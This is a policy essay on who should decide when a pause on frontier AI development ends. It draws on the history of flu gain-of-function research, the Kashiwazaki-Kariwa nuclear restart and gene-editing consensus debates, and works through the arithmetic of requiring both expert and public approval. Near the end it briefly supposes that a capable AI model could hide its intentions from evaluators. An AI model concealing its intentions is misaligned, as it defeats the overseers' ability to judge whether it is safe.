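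Britain's fertility regulator handled mitochondrial donation well, but Parliament had already decided to allow it in principle, and a failure would have harmed only a few families. Virology is a harder test of expert bodies because the danger was a pandemic. Scientists and officials tried both self-regulation and advisory boards to oversee much the same experiments.

### The flu researchers' own pause

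In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

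The journals that had received the two papers asked the biosecurity board for advice. The board has 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and 15 federal agencies send non-voting members, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board read both papers in full and advised leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government could only ask the journals to comply. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

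In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause, then ended it a year after the announcement. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter that ended it, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause had been meant to give them time to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and let governments review their rules. None of those aims required anyone to find that the experiments were safe, and a group that stops work to explain its benefits has more or less decided to resume it.

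The researchers argued that the benefits of studying a virus that spreads between mammals outweighed the risks, because one might evolve in nature anyway. But that depends on numbers they didn't give. Suppose nature has a 1% chance of producing such a virus in the next few years, and the experiments add a 0.1% chance of an equally bad escape. The research is then worthwhile only if it would prevent at least about a tenth of the deaths in a pandemic. AI developers could similarly argue that a hold should end because a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, and they should then give the public the same calculation.

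Still, the pause lasted about six times as long as the researchers had promised, although no law required it. It helped that few people had to agree. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that only four or five research groups were affected.

The researchers also told colleagues in the United States, and anyone elsewhere with American funding, to wait until the US government had decided on its conditions. Anthony Fauci, whose institute funded much of the work, said that the government had no moratorium of its own and would judge proposals case by case. The government had taken public comments on a draft of its funding rules until 10 January, which was about all the public contributed. The "broad international dialogue" praised in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* (Collins and Fauci, 2013) had included experts in biology,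 public health, security, law and science policy.

Fouchier, who didn't need to wait, asked whether the United States would have waited for the Netherlands. For most of the other researchers, a funder that could withhold grants acted as the regulator. Frontier AI companies have no such funder, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop. The pause covered some projects that few people considered dangerous, and officials later exempted about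 half of the 21 projects originally affected.

The government then commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and asked the biosecurity board for advice. Gryphon's report of more than 1,000 pages mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones. Gryphon couldn't reliably estimate the probability of an accident, because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor. So the board had no such estimate, and nobody had given it a threshold for acceptable risk. The board met in public and took comments, and the National Academies held two public symposiums. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some experiments might be too risky to do.

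The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. As in the Sanders–Casar bill, having a procedure was enough to end the pause, and individual projects came later. The department kept its reviewers' names and reasoning secret. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two public health researchers, complained in 2019 that it had approved dangerous flu experiments without telling the public why. The public could read Gryphon's assessment of the general risk, but not the case for the particular experiments that went ahead.

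The board was also not very independent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran it and funded much of the research in question. In July 2014, the NIH dismissed 11 of the board's members. It may have had good reasons for replacing them, but a body whose members can lose their seats this way would be in a poor position to tell a president that a hold on AI must continue.

### Another suspension in 2025

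The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one. A new review body will examine projects that might fall under the ban. The policy calls this body independent, but the body only makes recommendations to the agency that would fund the research. It also relies on scientists to report their own projects, though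 it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no danger. Each institution doing such work needs a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise. The government encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it, which is weaker than what the Cambridge board asked for in 1977.

The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy is so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function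 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology also objected, because stopping research can leave a country less prepared for an outbreak.

This applies only to federally funded research. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a president who wanted to pause it effectively and have an expert body decide when to end the pause would probably need Congress to legislate from the start.

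### Reasons to let a regulator decide

A standing body can decide quickly once it has rules to apply. The new pathogen reviewers should normally finish within 90 days. The 2014 US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted over three years, largely because nobody had agreed on the rules beforehand.

Specialists can also review evidence that is withheld from the public. The biosecurity board saw the full flu papers when the public could not, and an AI regulator could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. If a hold ended in steps, the same members could apply one standard throughout and remember what a developer had promised at the previous step. Members with fixed terms also wouldn't have to worry about the next election.

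American pathogen policy has been much less consistent. Presidents stopped the funding in 2014, restored it in 2017, tightened the rules in 2024 and suspended funding again in 2025, and each could ignore the advisory board. This is evidence against advisory boards more than against regulators, though regulators' independence also has limits: in June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partway through a fixed term.

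Relying on secret information also has risks. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of AI models' hacking abilities against a classified standard. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some test details have to stay secret, or developers would train their models to pass. But people who lose a decision can hardly accept it as fair if they aren't allowed to know the standard.

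### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control. AI companies face two opposite accusations of seeking it. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Dave Karpf worries that the checks proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei would be too weak to restrain the company. A captured body could make two mistakes at once. It might end a hold on terms that shut out everyone but the leading company, as Sacks's accusation implies, and accept that company's safety case too easily, as Karpf's worry implies.

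Karpf focuses on the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work in the same office, Karpf thinks they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

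He is right that voluntary access is a weak basis for oversight, since no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access. The argument about pay applies to both private evaluators and a public regulator, so it is less useful for choosing between them. The $10 million budget of the US government's AI testing centre would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each and leave nothing for computers. The centre's staff can move to Anthropic too. A government could raise salaries and make people wait before joining a company they had regulated, but it would still be competing for staff with some of the richest employers in the world.

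Amodei replies to Sacks that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The rules he proposed in June partly support this, since they would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

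These exemptions are a good answer to the objection as it applies to start-ups, but not as it applies to OpenAI or Google, which would have to meet rules modelled partly on what Anthropic already does. The rules could still be good, because a company can profit from a rule that everyone needs. People with no stake in the matter would have to examine the rules to find out whether they are needed.

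OpenAI says companies shouldn't decide at all. In a blueprint published in June, it wrote that choices about the pace of AI should be made "through democratic processes". Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. She found that the government's evaluators would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and that a developer could go ahead if they missed a deadline. If the same deadline rule applied to a hold on development, an understaffed agency could end the hold by accident, just by falling behind.

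### Who the experts would be

Many virologists understood the H5N1 experiments without having carried them out. Scientists normally publish their methods, which is why the two papers caused such alarm. In AI, most of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that own them. Khan points out that a frontier evaluation needs access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' own talent, none of which the government currently has. OpenAI's blueprint would fill this gap by having officials develop their tests with the companies. That would be fast, but Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology.

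A panel without company staff could still share one profession's outlook. The 40 people who ended the pause on H5N1 research were influenza researchers. The biosecurity board, which had a broader membership, had at first put more weight on the danger and later split over Fouchier's paper. This is only one case, but it suggests that a panel on AI should include people whose careers don't depend on AI, such as accident investigators and security specialists.

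Adding members wouldn't give a panel the authority to choose the risk threshold. The chair of the biosecurity board explained its original advice by saying that the possible harm from publication outweighed the benefits. The flu researchers said the opposite about their experiments. Neither group had public authority to weigh harm against benefit for everyone who might catch the virus. The 2026 policy has the same problem, since a reviewer can't determine from microbiology alone which consequences are "significant" for society.

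### Whether any existing body could certify the end of a hold

No expert body could make this decision at present. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best placed technically, with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and experience of testing models such as Mythos 5. But the British government set it up to do research, not to regulate, and it has depended on companies' cooperation. Even a British law couldn't easily stop an American company from training a model in Texas. Concern about Britain's access to American models could also distract the institute from the question it was supposed to judge. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn reports that the British government has since been studying how losing access to the best models would harm the country.

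The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research and don't prescribe policy. They presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the panel, says the first chance to give it more power will come in 2027 or 2028. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a former member, Nighat Dad, who said "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. The panel could perhaps still report whether scientists broadly agree that going further is safe, which is half of what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. To do that well, its members would need to see the companies' unpublished evidence.

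The American centre is at least in the right country. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes its work as making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating their systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control isn't among the examples, although it would be the main question in deciding whether to end a hold. The centre is also supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. In 1974 Congress split up the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, because the two jobs conflicted.

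CAISSI is also struggling. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lost the job within days of getting it. It has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that, according to two former officials, the government recently asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials will soften its findings.

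Congress could turn CAISSI into a body able to certify the end of a hold, but would have to give it a legal right to see the evidence, the power to refuse, protection for its leaders and a much larger budget. Amodei's June proposal would supply some of this by letting the government block the deployment of a dangerous model. But if the power covered only deployment, a company could still train the next model and use it internally, and the product reviews in Sanders's data centre bill leave the same gap.

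## Requiring both expert certification and public approval

Under double approval, the hold ends only if an expert body certifies safety and a public body, such as a legislature or a citizens' assembly, also agrees, and neither can overrule the other. The rule is meant to block steps that a regulator might approve but most people don't want, as well as steps that an assembly might approve but specialists consider reckless.

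Under an advisory system, like the one for American pathogen research, politicians hear from experts but can go ahead against their advice. A public body could instead set a risk threshold in advance and leave experts to apply it, but it would have no further say. Under double approval, the public body votes on each proposal to resume and can refuse it even if the experts think the risk is below the threshold.

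### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose experts wrongly approve 10% of unsafe restarts and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, while a public body makes each mistake 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals would let through only 3% of unsafe restarts (0.1 × 0.3), but it would also block 37% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

Compared with leaving the decision to the experts, adding the public body stops another 7 in every 100 unsafe restarts and another 27 in every 100 safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let q be the chance that a proposed restart is unsafe, L the loss from allowing an unsafe one and D the loss from blocking a safe one. The public body is worth adding if

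0.07qL > 0.27(1 − q)D.

L has to be about four times D if half of all proposals are unsafe, and about 380 times D if only one in a hundred is. D depends partly on the rules, because a refusal that developers can challenge next year does much less harm than a permanent one.

All this assumes that the public body makes up its own mind. The table shows what happens if it sometimes just follows the experts.

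| How often the public body follows the experts | Unsafe restarts that both approve | Safe restarts that they block |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 37% |
| Half the time | 6.5% | 23.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

When a public body defers to the experts, the protection it adds and the number of needless refusals it causes fall in the same proportion. If it always defers, requiring its approval only adds delay.

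Shared evidence is a worse problem, because a flawed test that misled the experts may well mislead the public body too. Suppose the public body approves 80% of the unsafe restarts that the experts wrongly approve, and still wrongly refuses 30% of safe ones. Then 8% of unsafe restarts get through, only two fewer in every hundred than if the experts decided alone, and the two bodies together still block 37% of safe restarts.

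If preventing mistakes were the only aim, a panel of nine independent experts that required seven votes to approve might do better than two bodies, though it too would be less reliable if its members relied on the same tests.

The calculation also counts every public refusal of a safe restart as a mistake. People might accept that a system is safe and still not want what it would do to their work, or they might reject a risk that the experts would accept. If the argument from consent is right, they are entitled to refuse for those reasons, and that entitlement is a stronger reason to hold a public vote than the vote's value as a second check on the evidence.

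### The restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Japan has used something close to double approval since the Fukushima accident. Before restarting a reactor, a company needs clearance from the Nuclear Regulation Authority and then, by custom, the consent of local politicians. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata Prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant, was a difficult case because its owner, Tepco, had also run Fukushima Daiichi.

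In 2012 a civic group collected 68,353 signatures from residents calling for a referendum, well above the 40,000 it needed, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal the following January. The Japan Times' *Assembly nixes Niigata nuclear referendum* (2013) reports that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted the state to take responsibility for the decision, while the Democratic Party of Japan objected that an either-or choice wouldn't reflect public opinion well enough. The assembly rejected another referendum proposal in April 2025, after a committee heard from experts. According to JAIF, a nuclear industry association, LDP members argued that the question was complex.

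In December 2017, the regulator gave Tepco permission to restart units 6 and 7, two of the seven reactors. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi consented almost eight years later, in November 2025. Tepco also needed years to modify the reactors, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026), so local politics wasn't the only reason for the wait.

Instead of a referendum, the prefecture held a series of surveys. In the last one, 61% of people living within 30 kilometres of the plant said the conditions for a restart hadn't been met, and 39% said they had, according to Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025). But World Nuclear News' *Niigata governor consents to restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors* reports a survey in which 50% favoured restarting unit 6 and 47% opposed it, with nearly 70% concerned about Tepco running it. Some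 people may have wanted the restart even though they thought the conditions were unmet. A governor judging whether the public agreed could have cited either result.

Hanazumi asked the assembly to judge his decision and said he would resign if members rejected it. On 22 December the assembly passed a small supplementary budget for work related to the restart, together with a resolution to keep him in office. Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025) puts the budget at ¥31 million, or about $197,000. The vote was a poor measure of consent, because a member who opposed the restart but wanted to keep the governor couldn't express both views.

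The assembly's approval wasn't very independent either. The LDP led both the assembly's majority and the national government, which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, had asked Hanazumi to approve the restart. Tepco had finished loading fuel into unit 6 in June, five months before he consented. It also offered the prefecture about ¥100 billion over ten years from the plant's revenue, and expected to earn an extra ¥100 billion a year from the two reactors. Sharing the gains with people who bear the risk is fair, but the offer also made refusal expensive, and an AI company could easily afford a similar one.

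Unit 6 started up on 21 January 2026 and began commercial operation in April. Hanazumi had asked the national government to act on seven points, including evacuation routes, but he accepted its promises before it had carried them out. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) that by September 2026, none of the 88 places on the main evacuation roads that needed work was finished, and builders had started on only seven. Even if the work goes to plan, about a fifth will remain unfinished in March 2030. More than 416,000 people live within about 30 kilometres of the plant.

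In November the prefecture also asked Tepco to deal with repeated security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's identity card to leave the site (日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026)). The reactor was still running that month. Once the prefecture had consented, it could still ask for improvements but had lost most of its bargaining power. Under a hold on AI, the public body should therefore vote only after inspectors or monitoring tools are in place, not in return for a promise to provide them.

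### "Broad societal consensus" on gene editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, and any resulting children can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington issued a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Neither *On Human Gene Editing* nor the Statement on Superintelligence appointed anyone to judge whether its conditions had been met.

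Scientific bodies soon stopped insisting on consensus. In February 2017 a committee of two American academies that had co-hosted the summit concluded that clinical trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had helped to write the 2015 statement, called this an about-face in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017). She objected that the committee had changed the question for the public from whether to allow germline editing at all to whether to allow it for enhancement as well as treatment.

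In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that week, condemned his work but left out the consensus condition. They proposed a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials and expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions.

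Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the 2017 committee, called a global consensus "simply impossible". She asked whether people were supposed to establish it by majority, polling or voting, and said some critics had "weaponized" the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium. Baylis quotes her in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* and suggests the condition may also have been dropped because it would have made scientists share the decision with everyone else.

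Carolyn Riley Chapman, another bioethicist, also thought consensus was unobtainable. One of her reasons was that people who give embryos the moral status of persons will object to destroying embryos that doctors don't select. Better evidence of safety wouldn't change their minds. Baylis replied that somebody would have to judge both conditions, since "safe enough" is no more objective than "settled enough". She pointed to earlier consensus on banning reproductive cloning and on ending embryo experiments after 14 days, but accepted that any consensus would be fragile. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’* includes both views. Both of Baylis's examples are limits on what scientists may do, and it may be easier to agree on a limit than on removing one.

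Baylis admitted in 2017 that she didn't fully know how to recognise a consensus. One standard she mentioned, from a women's peace camp, was that nobody felt others had misunderstood her position or denied it a proper hearing. Organisers of an assembly on AI could apply this standard by asking the members on the losing side whether they had received a fair hearing, and a law could require a majority of yes answers. This would test legitimacy more than agreement, and members who resented losing could abuse it.

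Lander, Baylis and 16 colleagues (2019), in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, tried to make the condition workable. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no clinical use, after which each country could decide for itself. To go ahead, a country would first have to give perhaps two years' notice, consult internationally, show that the use was justified and find broad societal consensus at home. They said consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and left national authorities to judge it. This settles who decides, but a government that wants to proceed would be judging whether its own people agree. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, reported that David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, still opposed a moratorium and called a ban "draconian".

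By the third summit, in 2023, the minimum conditions were reasonable safety and effectiveness, legal approval and rigorous oversight. The organisers noted that public debate hadn't concluded, but they no longer required consensus (Royal Society, *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit*, 2023). Legal approval is much easier to recognise than consensus, since a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. It is also less demanding, because a narrow majority can pass a law.

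Some groups still demand consensus. In May 2025 ISCT and two other gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing, partly because of "the absence of global ethical consensus" (ISCT, 2025). South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew its guidelines on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns and called for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the consultation began in October 2026.

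Nobody can tell yet whether the consensus condition was a permanent veto, because the safety condition has also gone unmet for all 11 years. The vagueness of the consensus condition made it easy to drop. A committee had written it into a statement with no legal force, and later committees with different members could leave it out. A law on AI could avoid this by replacing "consensus" with a named body, a fixed question and a required majority.

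### Which body goes first

If the experts go first, the public body can read a finished safety case and doesn't waste months on a proposal the experts would have rejected. But the public body then votes under pressure from a company that is ready to start, much as Hanazumi decided with fuel already in the reactor. The body may also defer more to the experts, which would make it a weaker check.

If the public body votes first, as Parliament did on mitochondrial donation, it can set conditions before a company has spent much money, but it has to approve a system that nobody has finished testing. As a compromise, the experts could publish their evidence but keep their verdict sealed until the public body has voted. Its members could then learn from the evidence but couldn't simply copy the verdict. The verdict would be hard to keep secret, though, and some members would reasonably want to know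 it before voting.

### Refusals and deadlock

A permanent refusal would be too harsh, because safety research may fix whatever was wrong. But letting developers reapply as often as they like makes it more likely that an unsafe proposal will eventually pass. If an unsafe proposal has a 3% chance of passing each time, it has a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. A safe proposal has a 95% chance of passing within three attempts. It therefore makes sense to allow a few attempts but require new evidence each time.

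A deadlock arises when one body approves and the other keeps refusing. If the experts approve but the public body doesn't, having the public body vote separately on the evidence and the risk would show whether more testing could help. If the public body wants to resume but the experts refuse, the hold should continue, but the experts should have to say what evidence is missing.

A legislature can always change the law to remove the experts' veto. Requiring both approvals can't prevent that in a democracy, but it makes legislators remove the veto openly and take responsibility for doing so.

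### What happens if nobody votes

The default can matter as much as the choice of deciders. Using the same error rates, and assuming that both bodies do vote, the possible rules compare like this:

| Rule | Unsafe restarts that go ahead | Safe restarts blocked | If neither body votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hold ends only if both bodies approve | 3% | 37% | It continues |
| The hold expires unless both bodies renew it | 37% | 3% | It ends |
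| The hold expires unless at least one body renews it | 3% | 37% | It ends |

If the hold lapses unless both bodies renew it, either body can end it alone. Compared with requiring both to approve a restart, this swaps the rates of wrongful restarts and wrongful delays, which is alarming if an unsafe restart could kill everyone. Letting either body renew the hold gives the same protection as ordinary double approval and also gives supporters of the hold a reason to make sure a vote takes place. However, people who want to resume could end the hold by stopping both bodies from meeting. A safer rule would require both bodies to vote by a set date, extend the hold briefly if either missed it, and allow a court to order the vote.

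### Approving one step at a time

Approving small steps limits the damage from a mistake, but requiring two approvals for each step could make progress extremely slow. If the experts certify a safe step 90% of the time and the public body independently approves it 70% of the time, the step gets both approvals 63% of the time. The chance that five safe steps in a row get both approvals at the first attempt is then 0.63⁵, or about 10%. If the public body instead approves all five steps in a single decision and the experts still certify each one separately, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

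The drawback is that the public body gives its approval before it has seen how the early steps went, so it should be able to withdraw that approval. A sensible rule would require both bodies to agree before development resumes but let either one stop it, at least until they have reviewed the problem. The original law would have to include this power, because by the time something goes wrong the public body may be as weak as Niigata's government is now. Withdrawal is most useful between steps, before the next model exists.

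### Agreement between democracies and other states

If the United States and China jointly halt frontier AI development, both have to agree before it can resume safely, but only the United States can hold a free vote. A treaty could require one international expert body to certify each step and let every state approve it under its own procedures. China's approval would then count as its government's agreement to the terms, without implying that the Chinese public had consented.

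Each additional veto makes agreement harder. If five governments each independently approve a safe step 70% of the time, all five will approve it only 17% of the time. Requiring expert certification as well lowers this to 15%. Requiring a large majority that includes the United States and China would block fewer safe steps, but it would leave people in smaller countries with less protection.

Lander and colleagues wanted to avoid a treaty for gene editing because they considered a ban with a mechanism for exceptions too rigid. They proposed that countries make voluntary pledges, informed by an international panel with one group covering the science and another the social and ethical questions. Eric Lander told Cohen that "international opprobrium" could enforce the pledges. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that either a moratorium or traditional law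 would achieve its aims. They preferred an "informed adaptive consensus" developed with researchers, clinicians and others working in the field, which would give much of the decision back to the people whose work was in question.

Voluntary pledges are less suitable for AI. One country's decision to train a more capable model could quickly end the hold everywhere, whereas a clinic that edits babies doesn't force other countries to do the same. Disapproval also works only if people find out in time. At least half a dozen scientists knew that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos, or had already done so, and kept quiet because he asked them to. A two-year notice period would still be worth borrowing because it would give other governments time to check the evidence and object, but it would need inspectors to make sure that nobody started early.

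### Whether the hold would ever end

The most serious objection to double approval is that a temporary hold could become permanent through inertia. Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. A hold on AI might be even harder to end, because experts may never be able to prove that a capable model isn't hiding its intentions. Meanwhile, chips and ideas would accumulate, so ending the hold would look riskier every year, and people who feared for their jobs would have a separate reason to keep it.

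Compulsory votes are a good way to prevent a hold from continuing through simple neglect. If both bodies have to vote every two years and give reasons, a hold can last 20 years only if at least one of them repeatedly chooses to keep it. There would also be strong pressure to resume development. Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted after nearly 14 years offline because a large company and the national government both wanted it to, even though most nearby residents thought the conditions hadn't been met.

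Votes can't help if experts still can't certify, after years of research, that the risk is below the threshold. Legislators would then have to choose between keeping the hold indefinitely and openly accepting a risk that nobody can measure well. Resuming development in small steps would make that choice less extreme. It would gradually use some of the accumulated chips and ideas, and each step would give researchers a slightly more capable system to study before the vote on the next.
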